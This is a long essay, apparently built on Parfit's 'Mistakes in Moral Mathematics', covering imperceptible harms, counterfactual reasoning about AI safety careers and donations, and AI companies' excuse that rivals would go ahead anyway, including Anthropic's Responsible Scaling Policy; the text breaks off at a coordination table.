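Each person ends up just as well or badly off in both cases, so Parfit held that the acts are equally right or wrong. He allowed that blame may differ. A soldier who kills civilians with a bayonet may show a worse character than a bomber who kills them from above the clouds, although the soldier's act is no worse. Similarly, some new recruits to the Harmless Torturers might have refused to serve in the Bad Old Days.

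Parfit recommended using such pairs to correct our feelings. Someone whose car pollutes a city should imagine imposing the same total pollution on one person, which he would find much harder. The pairs also apply to charity. According to Parfit, Oxfam was more efficient than schemes in which a donor supports a particular child, but people may prefer those schemes because they know that someone has benefited a lot.

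The equivalence holds when everybody acts, because the pain then ends up spread in the same way in both cases. The nephew, however, acts alone. If he presses the button, a thousand people each feel an unnoticeable amount of extra pain, whereas if he turned one victim's switch a thousand times, that victim would be in agony. Someone who thinks suffering is worse when it falls on one person can therefore accept everything Parfit says about Glover Pairs and still think the nephew does very little harm.

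### Pain or risk?

In *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, Kristin Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees with Parfit that we should not ignore small effects on many people, but thinks he defends this badly. She finds three arguments in his chapter: that people can be mistaken about their own pain, that we can count the total effect of each person's acts, and that counting total effects gives a simple account of why the torturers act wrongly. Parfit had already admitted to misstating the first, and Bart Gruzalski had criticised the second, so she concentrates on the third.

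She first objects to Parfit's claim about transitivity. She argues that if people can be wrong about their own pain, we can't be sure what they are describing, and so cannot know whether "at least as bad as" is transitive. The possibility of error isn't enough to show this, since people misread thermometers and we still know that "at least as hot as" is transitive. But we can check one thermometer against another, while for pain we have little to go on except what the sufferer tells us.

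Her complaint about simplicity is stronger. Unlike the torturers, polluters usually don't know exactly what the others are doing. According to Shrader-Frechette, fallout from American nuclear tests between 1951 and 1962 reached about 400,000 servicemen. Thousands of them, or their survivors, later claimed that it had caused injury or death, but courts had awarded benefits to only ten men, because it was hard to prove that all the exposures needed to cause such an illness had occurred. If we call an act wrong because of what a set of acts does together, anyone accused of it can reply that nobody has shown that the other acts took place.

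She would judge single acts by the risk they add. Engineers estimated that one rad of radiation, a unit of absorbed dose, causes an average of about 0.0002 cancers per person exposed. An agency that exposes a million people to one rad each can therefore expect to cause about two hundred cancers, even if none of those people feels anything. This risk explains why the agency acts wrongly, and the explanation doesn't require any claims about groups or unnoticeable pain.

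Cancer, however, is the kind of effect that Parfit set aside, because people notice it. In his case of the torturers, Shrader-Frechette suggests that a jolt too small to hurt may still bring the victim closer to the point at which he will feel pain. This helps only if there is such a point, which would mean that some small increase does make a noticeable difference.

### Must some step be felt?

The philosopher Shelly Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that at least one of the small steps in the puzzle must be noticeable. He agrees with Parfit's opponents that an unnoticeable increase in pain is hard to take seriously, since pain is bad because of how it feels.

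He imagines one victim, wired to a machine with a thousand switches, and asks the victim, "Are you in pain?" With no switches on, the victim answers no. If no single switch makes a difference the victim can notice, he must give the same answer with one switch on as with none, the same with two as with one, and so on. He would then still answer no with all thousand on, although he would be in agony. So at least one switch must make a difference he can notice.

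Kagan thinks this proves that the Harmless Torturers, as Parfit describes them, could not exist, even in imagination. If some switches do make a noticeable difference, each torturer risks flipping one of them, and his act is wrong because of its expected harm.

Julia Nefsky replied to him that year in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm*. She objects that his argument proves only that the victim's answer changes at some point, not that the victim feels any different. "In pain" is vague, like "red". Suppose someone looks at a thousand patches of colour running from red to orange, each indistinguishable from its neighbours. If we ask her whether each patch is red, she has to stop saying yes somewhere, but she may stop only because she has to draw a line, not because that patch looks different to her from the one before.

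Parfit's experiment with the bell supports Nefsky here. His volunteers compare their pain with what it was five seconds earlier, while Kagan's victim says whether he is in pain at all. The same person could answer "no worse" at every bell and still, at some point, begin to say that he is in pain. Parfit expected the volunteers to reach a first moment when they were inclined to think their pain worse than at the start. He attributed this to memory and did not think they would have noticed the pain getting worse at that moment. Nefsky's objection shows that Kagan has not ruled out cases in which no step is felt, but it does not prove that there are such cases.

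Chappell avoids the problem by distinguishing how a pain feels from what the sufferer judges about it. The first and last states on the machine feel different, but they would feel the same if every state felt exactly like the next. So at least two neighbouring states must feel different, whether or not the victim can tell. This argument resembles Kagan's, but it doesn't rely on the victim's answers. Someone could resist it only by denying that there are facts about how a pain feels beyond what the sufferer can tell, or by denying that such facts are exact enough to be the same or different.

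Chappell then works out the average effect of a turning. Suppose mild pain scores 0 points and severe torture 100. A thousand turnings raise a victim's pain by 100 points, so the average turning adds a tenth of a point. Each button turns the switch on a thousand machines, so a press adds 100 points on average, as much as torturing one person fully. The turnings need not have equal effects, as long as the increases add up to the total. Someone who gives up transitivity can reject the calculation, because he cannot put pains on a scale. The five hundred and first turning may also add more or less than the average, but the average is the Single Torturer's best estimate if he doesn't know what that turning does.

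With a thousand victims, it hardly matters whether Kagan or Parfit is right about the steps. Suppose each victim's pain rises in ten noticeable steps of ten points, which come at different turnings for different people. Each press then has a one in a hundred chance of causing a step in any given victim, so on average ten people feel their pain get worse by ten points, again a total of a hundred points. The chance that nobody feels a difference is about one in 23,000. So if Kagan is right, a Harmless Torturer almost certainly hurts someone noticeably, while on Parfit's view he hurts everyone a little.

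Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, explains such wrongs without assuming that anyone feels any single step. He argues that people act wrongly when they ignore the risk that their acts will combine with other people's to have a perceptible effect. On this view, the Harmless Torturers act wrongly, and so does anyone who pollutes without knowing what others will do. The view doesn't seem to apply to the nephew if he knows that he is acting alone, so people who are sure that he does nothing wrong may prefer it.

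### Butchers, fishermen and commuters

Many real cases may involve no unnoticeable pain, because most acts have no effect and an occasional one has a large effect. Kagan calls these triggering cases. His example is buying a chicken, and he assumes that the bird's suffering on a factory farm outweighs the pleasure of eating it. A butcher orders a new crate of twenty-five chickens for every twenty-five he sells. A customer who doesn't know how many others will come has a one in twenty-five chance of triggering an order for twenty-five more birds, so the expected effect of her purchase is the suffering of one bird.

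Kagan then points out that a purchase makes a difference only if the day's total is a multiple of twenty-five, in which case every purchase does, not just the twenty-fifth. If exactly fifty people buy chickens that day, the butcher orders two crates, and he would have ordered only one if any of the fifty had stayed away. If sixty-seven buy, he orders two crates whether or not any one of them stays away, so no single purchase makes a difference, not even the fiftieth. The customer should therefore consider the chance that the total will be a multiple of twenty-five.

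She may know enough to put that chance far below one in twenty-five. Kagan accepts that if she knew that exactly sixty-six others would buy, her purchase would do no harm. Suppose, more realistically, that the shop sells between 80 and 95 chickens every day. It then always orders three crates, and no single customer can change that. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, disputes the appeal to expected consequences made by Kagan, Parfit and others. A customer who wants to rely on that appeal needs evidence about how shops and farms respond to sales. Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, argues that expected value faces a similar problem with climate change. It creates a dilemma, because it implies either that individuals have no duty to cut their emissions or that they have implausibly strict ones.

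Parfit's own practical cases are less controversial because the harm to each person is trivial but could be noticed. In one, many fishermen share a lake. Any of them can catch more by not limiting his catch, but this lowers the total catch by much more. The loss to each of the others is so small that the fishermen think it does not count. They therefore don't limit their catches, none of them believes he is doing wrong, and after a few seasons they cannot feed their children.

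Commuters make the same mistake when they drive to work in a city where cars slow down the buses. Parfit supposes that each driver saves himself some time but delays a thousand other people by two seconds each. The delay is trivial to each person, but the total is about thirty-three minutes. If driving saves each person ten minutes and a thousand and one people do it, each of them gains ten minutes and loses thirty-three. By adding up the delays, a commuter can see that he is doing more harm than good, even if he doesn't believe in unnoticeable harm.

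### The Triviality Problem

In a talk near the end of his life, Parfit called the failure to add up very small effects the Triviality Problem. He considered the belief that we ought to give one person an extra year of life rather than give each of many people an extra minute. Suppose a million helpers can each give either one of a million people an extra year or all of them an extra minute. If each helper gives a year to a different person, everyone gains a year. If each helper gives everyone a minute, everyone gains a million minutes, or about 1.9 years. Parfit concluded that the belief is clearly false, and he argued the same way about relieving pain.

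The belief that a year for one person is always better than a minute for each of a million causes a problem even if we consider the helpers one at a time. Suppose they all start by giving minutes and then switch, one after another, to giving years. The belief implies that every switch is an improvement, yet once they have all switched, everyone is worse off than at the start. Someone who trusts the belief can still restrict it to a helper who acts alone, whose minutes would not add to anyone else's. Parfit's case does not refute that restricted belief, just as the Glover Pairs leave room for doubt about the nephew.

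Parfit then described two explanations of why the Harmless Torturers act wrongly. On the single-act view, each does wrong by imposing a great amount of pain, however thinly he spreads it. On the many-acts view, each does wrong because his act belongs to a set of acts that together inflict great pain. Parfit defended the many-acts view because it is "less counterintuitive". This position is close to what he had written in 1984 and the opposite of his choice in 1988. But he kept part of the draft's position, saying that it is important that we can appeal to the effects of each particular act, and that in some cases an appeal to what we together do will not give the right conclusion.

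He also kept the idea behind the Glover Pairs in a claim he called (Q): if the same burdens fall on people in two possible states of affairs, it makes no difference to how bad those states are whether one person imposes them on one person or many people impose them on many. His last example uses (Q). Each of a million people can save himself an hour of pain by causing either one other person a whole day of pain or a million people a millionth of a day each, which is less than a tenth of a second. Nobody would think it right to cause the whole day of pain. But if everyone spreads the pain instead, they save themselves a million hours of pain and inflict a million days.

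According to a comment under the transcript, Parfit's friend Anders Sandberg asked him afterwards about the moral relevance of Apple laptops starting half a second more slowly. Parfit ignored the question, which was apparently a joke. If a hundred million people each start a laptop once a day, they lose about nineteen months in total every day. By (Q), the delay is as bad as any other arrangement in which each of them loses the same three minutes a year. To say that the delay is as bad as killing people, we would also have to believe that a great many tiny losses to different people can add up to the loss of a life, which (Q) does not imply.

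## How can one person working on AI safety estimate the difference they make?

Parfit's rescuers know how many people each choice will save. Someone deciding whether to work on AI safety knows far less, but she can still apply (C6) by comparing how things would go overall under each of her options. She can do this in four steps:

1. List the options, including the dull ones, such as staying in her present job and giving money.
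2. Describe what would happen under each option, and not only what she would do herself.
3. Include what other people would do under each option, such as who would take a job that she turned down and what that person would do if she accepted it.
4. Add up the good in each description, weighting uncertain results by their probability, and choose the option with the highest total.

The third step is easy to skip, and doing only half of it can give the wrong answer.

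People who work on AI safety sometimes measure their work by how much it lowers the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. To compare jobs, the unit here is a one-in-a-million reduction in that chance, which some of them call a microdoom. About eight billion people are alive, so if the catastrophe would kill everyone, one unit saves about 8,000 lives in expectation, not counting future generations.

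### A worked example

In a made-up example, Leila can join a safety team that has three members and needs a fourth. With four members, the team will lower the risk by 100 units, and with three it will achieve nothing. Working alone, she could lower the risk by 20 units. On the share-of-the-total view, she should join because her share of the team's reduction would be 25 units, which is more than 20. She should also join on the counterfactual view if nobody else could take the post, since the total reduction would be 100 units if she joins and 20 if she doesn't.

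Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance that another applicant, Omar, is good enough to take the post if Leila refuses it, and that the team would do 95 per cent as well with him as with her. If she works alone, the expected total is 0.95 × 95 + 20, or 110.25. If she joins, it is 100. So she should work alone, although her share of the team's work would still be 25 if she joined.

This leaves out what Omar would do if Leila took the post. Suppose that, if he is good enough for the team, he would lower the risk by 15 units in another job. If she joins, the expected total is then 100 + 0.95 × 15, or 114.25, so she should join after all.

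Omar's other job may also have another applicant. Suppose Priya would take it if Omar didn't, and would lower the risk by 12 units, but would leave the field if he took it. If Leila works alone, Priya is certain to have the job, and the total rises to 122.25. If Leila joins, there is a 95 per cent chance that Omar has the job and a 5 per cent chance that Priya does, and the total is 114.85, so Leila should now work alone.

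| What Leila takes into account | Total if she joins | Total if she works alone | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only her own work and the team's | 100 | 20 | Join |
| Omar might replace her | 100 | 110.25 | Work alone |
| Omar would otherwise do another job | 114.25 | 110.25 | Join |
| Priya would otherwise do that job | 114.85 | 122.25 | Work alone |

The better choice changes from each row to the next, although Leila's own work stays the same. On the share-of-the-total view, she should join every time, which is right in two of the four rows, but only by luck. To get a reliable answer, she has to follow the chain of replacements until it reaches someone who would leave the field, or until the differences are too small to matter.

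Let p be the chance that someone replaces Leila, T what the team would achieve with that person, and d what the replacement would otherwise add elsewhere, after subtracting what anyone he displaced would have done. The total is 100 + pd if she joins and pT + 20 if she works alone, so she should join when p × (T − d) is less than 80. With p at 95 per cent and T at 95, she should join if d is more than about 10.8. A small change in d can therefore reverse the answer, since she should work alone if Omar would add ten units elsewhere but join if he would add twelve.

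Leila also has to value Omar's other work by her own standards. According to *Replaceability with differing priorities*, someone who takes a job from an equally suitable person may mostly be contributing to that person's priorities, which can differ a good deal from her own. If Omar would move to a project that he values at 15 units but Leila values at five, she should work alone. But he may also do more than she expects. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* describes how taking a contested job can free another applicant for one that would have stayed empty. If Omar's other job is like that, nobody like Priya would have done it without him, so all of his 15 units count.

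### Would somebody else do the job?

When the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours began in 2012, one of its key ideas was replaceability, meaning how much of a person's work someone else would otherwise do, and how well. A surgeon who performs a hundred life-saving operations seems to save a hundred lives, but someone else would probably have performed many of them if she had chosen another career. 80,000 Hours still defended this point in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), but said that it had sometimes presented the idea too simply. People had argued that they would achieve almost nothing at a good charity, because someone else would otherwise take the job.

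The post gives three reasons for doubting this, each about one number in Leila's calculation. The employer may not find anyone else at the same salary, so p may be low. The next-best candidate may be much worse than the one who gets the offer, so T may be low. And whoever would have taken the job can now work for another useful organisation, so d may be high. 80,000 Hours worried that it had put some people off jobs at high-impact organisations, including 80,000 Hours itself, and apologised.

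In *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020), Todd, who then ran 80,000 Hours, gives his own views in conversation with his colleague Arden Koehler. He suggests dividing the difference a person really makes by what they seem to achieve directly. If a doctor seems to save a hundred lives but adds only ten to the number saved, this fraction is 10 per cent. In the second row of Leila's table, her joining raises the team's expected result from 90.25 to 100, so her fraction is just under 10 per cent. When we add Omar's other job in the third row, it rises to 24 per cent.

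Todd expects the correction to vary by profession. When more people are willing to do a job, pay falls slightly and employers hire a few more people, so a newcomer adds something even to a crowded profession. But he thinks the number of British barristers is fixed, so a new barrister mostly takes someone else's place. If he had to guess, he would put the average correction for these effects at one half. Koehler said this sounded "suspiciously convenient".

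Todd concluded that people choosing careers should think less about replaceability than about the organisation's impact, their fit for the work and the skills they would gain, because these often make far more than a twofold difference. This is good advice for someone whose best option looks ten times better than the next. But Leila's options are close together, and the correction for replaceability in Todd's doctor example is tenfold. His conclusion depends on his guess about the average correction.

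He also thinks that the top candidate for a job might well achieve twice as much as the next, even when hundreds of people apply. Whether a large number of applicants makes the winner easier to replace depends on how unequal their abilities are. If ability were spread evenly from 0 to 100, the best of ten applicants would on average be about nine points ahead of the second, and the best of 670 only about 0.15 points ahead. If ability instead follows a Pareto distribution, as large fortunes often do, a few people are far ahead of the rest, and the ratio between the best and the second best tends to be the same however many people apply. With an exponent of 2, which sets how unequal people are, the best applicant has an even chance of being at least 41 per cent better than the runner-up, whether ten people apply or 670.

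This compares the two best applicants, but an employer may pick neither. If the tests are poor, the person who gets the offer may be no better than the runner-up, even if applicants differ greatly in ability. So Leila should treat the offer as some evidence that she is better than Omar, but not as proof.

### What employers say

Recent interviews give some idea of these numbers for AI safety. MATS Research, which trains researchers for the field, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. They complained most about a shortage of senior people who could supervise juniors. Even organisations with money to spend could not train many new people, so they hired only those who could work almost unsupervised. MATS describes the report as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, and it covers few governance organisations. MATS also uses the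 report to ask for donations to its training programmes, so it has an interest in concluding that the field needs better pipelines.

*New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 further interviews, 18 of them with experienced professionals trying to enter the field. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post, and one hiring manager regularly saw at least twenty candidates in a round who seemed qualified to advance. Yet posts stayed empty for months, and some interviewees said employers openly preferred an empty post to the risk of a bad hire. Most of the professionals came forward after reading an earlier article on the subject, so people struggling to get in may be over-represented.

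A long list of applicants therefore doesn't show that a replacement is likely. If an employer would rather leave the post empty than appoint the runner-up, p is close to zero, even with 670 applicants. But having twenty qualified candidates suggests that someone nearly as good is often available if the employer is willing to appoint them. Neither set of interviews measures how much worse the runner-up would have done, which is the number Leila most needs.

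The shortage of supervisors also affects junior and senior people differently. A junior researcher who joins a team takes up supervision that another junior could have had. If the two are about equally good and the other finds no place elsewhere, the one who joined adds very little. A senior researcher can create places. If she supervises three juniors who would otherwise have found no job in the field, and each lowers the risk by five units more than they would have done outside it, her supervision adds 15 units to whatever her own research achieves.

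The interviews may soon be out of date. The organisations that MATS Research interviewed expected AI tools to reduce demand for junior technical work within two to five years, and to increase demand for people with good judgement about which research to do. If so, a junior's estimate for the next year may be a poor guide to the rest of his career.

### Giving money and working with others

A donor can use the same procedure. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* uses the example of a research institute that is $100,000 short. Suppose filling the gap is worth ten units of risk reduction, and a donor could instead spend the money on a student fellowship worth six. If she funds the fellowship, there is a 70 per cent chance that other donors will fill the institute's gap. If she fills the gap, there is a 70 per cent chance that those donors will fund something else worth five units.

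If she ignores the other donors, she compares ten units with six and funds the institute. If she realises that they may fund the institute without her, but forgets that they would spend that money elsewhere if she funded it, she compares ten with 6 + 0.7 × 10, or 13, and funds the fellowship. If she counts both effects, funding the institute is worth 10 + 0.7 × 5, or 13.5, so she should fund it. 80,000 Hours adds that the institute's leaders would also save the time they would have spent raising money.

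80,000 Hours calls it single-player thinking to assume that other people will do the same thing whatever we choose. It recommends what it calls the portfolio approach to people who belong to a community with shared aims:

1. List the best opportunities open to the whole community.
2. Work out who would ideally do what.
3. Ask what one person can do to move the community towards that arrangement.

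Under this approach, the better choice can be the job in which a person achieves less herself. Suppose there are two vacancies, one in research and one choosing which projects a foundation will fund. Asha would achieve 30 units of good in research and 20 at the foundation, while Ben would achieve 25 in research and five at the foundation. If Ben will take whichever job Asha leaves, the total is 35 units when she does research and 45 when she goes to the foundation.

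The counterfactual view gives the same answer, because Ben's change of job is one of the results of Asha's choice. 80,000 Hours accepts that real communities respond only partly to what one member does. It says that thinking about the next person or dollar is sound as long as we allow for how others respond.

### What one more person adds to a field

One person's marginal effect can be far from the field's average effect, so it is a mistake to estimate how much the whole field lowers the risk and divide by the number of people in it. This shorter method applies the share-of-the-total view to a field, and it goes wrong for the same reason it did for teams.

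Suppose that a field of n people lowers the risk by k × ln(n) units, so that each doubling of the field adds the same amount. The average effect per person is k × ln(n)/n, but one more person adds only about k/n, so the average is about ln(n) times the marginal effect. If n and k are both 1,000, the field lowers the risk by about 6,900 units, or 6.9 per person, but a newcomer adds only about one. Someone who could lower the risk by three units outside the field would join if she went by the average, and the risk would be about two units higher than if she had stayed out.

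The factor of seven depends on the logarithm, and other assumptions lead to other factors:

| How the field's total effect grows | Average divided by marginal effect, with 1,000 people |
|---|---|
| In proportion to its size | 1 |
| With the square root of its size | 2 |
| With the logarithm of its size | 6.9 |
| With the square of its size | 0.5 |

The last row describes a field in which people make one another more productive, which may happen while the field is still small. The average then understates what a newcomer adds. Nobody has measured which row fits AI safety. That would require knowing how likely a catastrophe is now and how likely it would have been with fewer people working to prevent it.

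The number of people is the one input that someone can try to count. *Safety Research & Resources*, a wiki page, gives the equivalent of about 600 full-time people in technical AI safety in 2025 and about 500 in governance and policy, with the total growing by about 25 per cent a year. The figures come from a tally of organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety. The compiler estimated each organisation's staff, partly from its website, and some estimates were far off. The tally lists ten people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but someone there put the true number nearer eighteen. It lists 25 at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where a researcher thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant.

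The wiki page also quotes an 80,000 Hours estimate of "several thousand people", which includes researchers at large AI companies and universities. The newest figure, from a Bloomberg opinion column, is lower and much rougher. Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would be a few hundred. These figures differ about tenfold, mainly because they count different people. In the logarithmic model, the estimated difference a newcomer makes varies by the same factor.

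A calculation from 2023 shows what this does to estimates for a single career. It assumed that 350 people were working on AI safety, that 100,000 would be the ideal number, and that a field of that size would lower the risk by 20 percentage points, or 200,000 units. With a logarithmic effect, one more person then lowers the risk by

200,000 ÷ ln(100,000) ÷ 350 ≈ 50 units.

The table keeps the other assumptions and changes only the number of people already in the field.

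| People already in the field | Effect of one more person | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| 350 | 50 | 291 |
| 1,100 | 16 | 111 |
| 4,000 | 4 | 36 |

If the field grows from 1,100 people by 25 per cent a year, it will have about 3,400 people after five years, and the effect of adding one more person will fall from 16 units to about five. So someone starting a long career should not use today's figure for every year of it.

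The same calculation included two other models. One assumed that growth from 350 people to 10,000 would lower the risk linearly by ten percentage points, or about ten units for each new person. The other assumed that the 350 people were already lowering the risk by ten points and that a tenth of them accounted for nine-tenths of the effect. The mean contribution was then 286 units, but the median was only 31. This second model allows for large differences between people, but it still divides up a total that the field has supposedly achieved. The 286 units are 100,000 divided by 350, so they don't measure what a newcomer would add, even if she expects to be an average member.

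In all three models, the figure of 350 people was the only input close to a count, and the others were guesses. The logarithmic model also implies that those 350 people had already lowered the risk of catastrophe by about ten percentage points, which nobody can check. I would use such models to see how the answer changes with the assumptions, but I wouldn't quote the 50 units as an estimate of what a researcher achieves.

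They also assume that the work helps. *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* quotes a speaker who worries that raising awareness of the dangers of AI may have helped to speed up its development. We should subtract the expected harm, as with the voter who may have picked the worse candidate. A project with a 70 per cent chance of lowering the risk by 20 units and a 30 per cent chance of raising it by 10 is therefore worth 14 minus 3, or 11 units.

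### When the baseline is unknown

A sceptic can object that the procedure requires facts nobody can have. If Leila takes the job, she will never see how Omar would have done in it. 80,000 Hours made much the same complaint in 2015, saying it is very hard to know what would have happened if someone had not taken a job.

The share-of-the-total view also requires knowing a baseline, though only for the team as a whole. Leila needs only the team's result and the number of members to calculate her share, but the team's 100 units are already a comparison with what would have happened without the team. If another group would have made the same discovery a month later, the team may have achieved almost nothing, and Leila's share is a quarter of that.

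Leila also needs less information than the sceptic supposes. She should join when p × (T − d) is less than 80. Suppose she is sure that the team would do no better with Omar than with her, and that Omar would do no harm elsewhere. Then she should join if the chance that he would replace her is below 80 per cent, or if the team would achieve less than 80 units with him. What Omar would do instead matters only if he is both likely to replace her and nearly as good as she is. She may be able to judge this roughly even if she could never defend a figure of 95 per cent.

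Leila can also ask employers what they would do if they couldn't hire her, as 80,000 Hours suggests. An employer trying to recruit her has a reason to say she is irreplaceable, so she should ask specific questions, such as whether they have a second candidate they would offer the post to, or whether they would advertise it again. A trial period would also help. She would learn how she compares with the rest of the team, and according to MATS Research, employers trust having worked with someone more than they trust interviews or publications.

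Some errors cancel out when both options are in the same field. If Leila has overestimated the danger from AI by a factor of two, she should halve every number in her table, which leaves the comparisons unchanged. A mistake about how much safety research can achieve also cancels out if it affects her estimates for the team's work and her own in the same proportion. That mistake would not cancel out if she were choosing between technical research and a government post, since new laws might work even if the research didn't, or the other way round.

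When Leila has estimated many jobs, she should distrust the highest estimate. Suppose ten jobs are equally good and her guess about each is as likely to be too high as too low. She will almost certainly have overestimated the job at the top of her list. She can correct for this by moving her roughest estimates towards what is typical of such jobs, which will sometimes put a well-understood job above a speculative one. 80,000 Hours' other advice also helps, because she can usually judge her fit for the work and the skills she would learn more easily than she can judge Omar's plans.

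None of this settles a choice between AI safety and another cause, because in that comparison the size of the risk and the effect of the work no longer cancel out. Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate, at least a one in 100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe for a billion dollars, comes to at most $100 million per unit. Suppose a career in AI safety costs $6 million (thirty years at $200,000 a year) and one more person lowers the risk by the 16 units in the table for a field of 1,100. Each unit then costs about $380,000. If we count only people alive today, preventing one expected death costs about $12,500 on the first estimate and $47 on the second. A donor who thinks bed nets save a life for about $5,000 should buy nets if she believes the first estimate and fund safety research if she believes the second.

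## What should AI developers and staff do when others would go ahead anyway?

The jobs Leila was considering would all lower the risk from AI. People who build the most capable AI models may be raising it, and some defend themselves as Glover's scientist did, by saying that if they stop, someone else will do it.

When an AI company excuses its work by saying that others would go ahead anyway, it is claiming that a rival would build the same thing, just as soon and just as dangerously, whatever the company chose. If any part of that claim is false, the company would make a difference by stopping.

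Suppose that only two companies, Aster and Birch, could train a certain powerful model. The chance of a catastrophe is 5 per cent if Aster trains it and zero if neither company does. The table gives the chance if Aster stops, under different assumptions about Birch.

| What Birch does if Aster stops | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Trains the same model, as soon and as dangerously | 5% |
| Tries, but has a one in five chance of failing | 4% |
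| Takes a year longer, while safety researchers cut the danger by a fifth | 4% |
| Trains it with more care | 3% |
| Trains it with less care | 8% |
| Has a one in ten chance of stopping too | 4.5% |

The excuse that others would go ahead anyway justifies Aster's going ahead only in the top row, where Birch would take less care. In that case, going ahead lowers the risk by three percentage points. In the other rows, Aster lowers the risk by stopping.

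The excuse also wrongly assumes that Aster and Birch are competing for one place, like applicants for the scientist's job, when AI companies train their models alongside one another. If Birch will train a model in any case, and each model has an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe is 9.75 per cent if both companies train models and 5 per cent if only Birch does. Aster would therefore nearly halve the risk by stopping.

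When the top row is nearly right, a very small chance of influencing Birch can decide whether Aster should stop. If there is a one in a hundred chance that Birch would stop because Aster did, stopping lowers the risk by a twentieth of a percentage point, which saves four million lives in expectation if the catastrophe would kill everyone. If Birch is the careless company, Aster should stop only if the chance that Birch would follow is more than three in eight.

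Aster also has to count the good its model would do, but the excuse that others would go ahead anyway applies to benefits as well as harms. If Birch would build the same model just as soon, the world would get the same medicines from Birch. So a company can't say both that others would do exactly the same work and that the world would lose the benefits if the company stopped.

### A pledge that depends on rivals

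Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, changed its safety policy in 2026 because of what its rivals might do. It had described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

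Anthropic says in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in February 2026, that it cannot commit to the full set of safeguards alone. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem. It says the situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

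Anthropic did not drop the idea of delaying altogether. It still promises to delay in two situations:

- It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case for safety. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

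Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Anthropic has kept its pledge to delay for two kinds of case in which the excuse that others would go ahead anyway fails, either because nobody else would do the work as soon or because nobody else would do it as dangerously. It promises no delay when a careless rival is close behind. That may be the usual case, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

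The policy also allows Anthropic to justify going ahead by what it calls marginal risk analysis, arguing that its own systems add relatively little to the risks that other companies' systems "unavoidably" pose. This is the counterfactual view, and it is the right way to judge one company's choice if the other risks really are unavoidable. But suppose that five companies are about to release models that would help terrorists make the same weapon, and that any one release would bring a 10 per cent chance of disaster. Each company can correctly argue that its own release adds nothing to the risk. If all five rely on this argument, all five will release their models, although they could have removed the whole risk by holding back together.

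Anthropic has put some checks on its use of this argument. It has to publish what it knows about its competitors' precautions, admit when the absolute risk is high, and report what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in a decision, its board and a separate trust have to approve the report.

The five releases are overdetermined, like the deaths caused by the two shooters. On Parfit's 1984 view, each company may be acting wrongly, and each ought to persuade the others to hold back if it can. That obligation is close to Anthropic's duty to report its advocacy. On his 1988 view, the five together act wrongly, but each should judge its own release by its expected benefit, taking into account any chance that another company will hold back or fail.

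A shooter who holds his fire can't make things worse, but Anthropic thinks a company could do so by stopping AI development. Its position is closer to Y's in Case Three. To save someone else, Y may kill the man X has poisoned, but only because X would have poisoned him anyway. If Anthropic's own progress makes its rivals hurry, it causes some of the risk that it treats as unavoidable.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, acknowledges that a company influences others more when it leads, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He still thinks the overall risk is lower than it would be if Anthropic did not exist. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and that the harm outweighs the benefit if even the best practices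 are inadequate.

The evaluation organisation METR found that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a post by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity. Sceptics replied that the published evidence was thin and that spending on computing power had grown even faster. Nobody has compared an estimate of how much Anthropic has sped up its rivals with an estimate of how much safer it has made them.

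Amodei compares the world with Anthropic to a world in which it never existed. That is the relevant comparison for deciding whether to found the company, but to decide whether to pause next month, Anthropic has to compare pausing with not pausing. Even if he is right that Anthropic's existence has lowered the risk, pausing for a while could lower it further.

### Who slows down first?

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that the signatories, who included Amodei, asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The statement doesn't call for a pause. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated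 research*, its key sentence is about the pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. That is right if each company would race even when it was sure that the others would slow down. But companies that care only about preventing a catastrophe may instead face a coordination problem. Suppose that Aster and Birch each have to choose between racing and slowing down, with these chances of catastrophe:

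| | Birch slows down | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| Aster slows down | 2% | 12% |
| Aster races | 12% | 10% |

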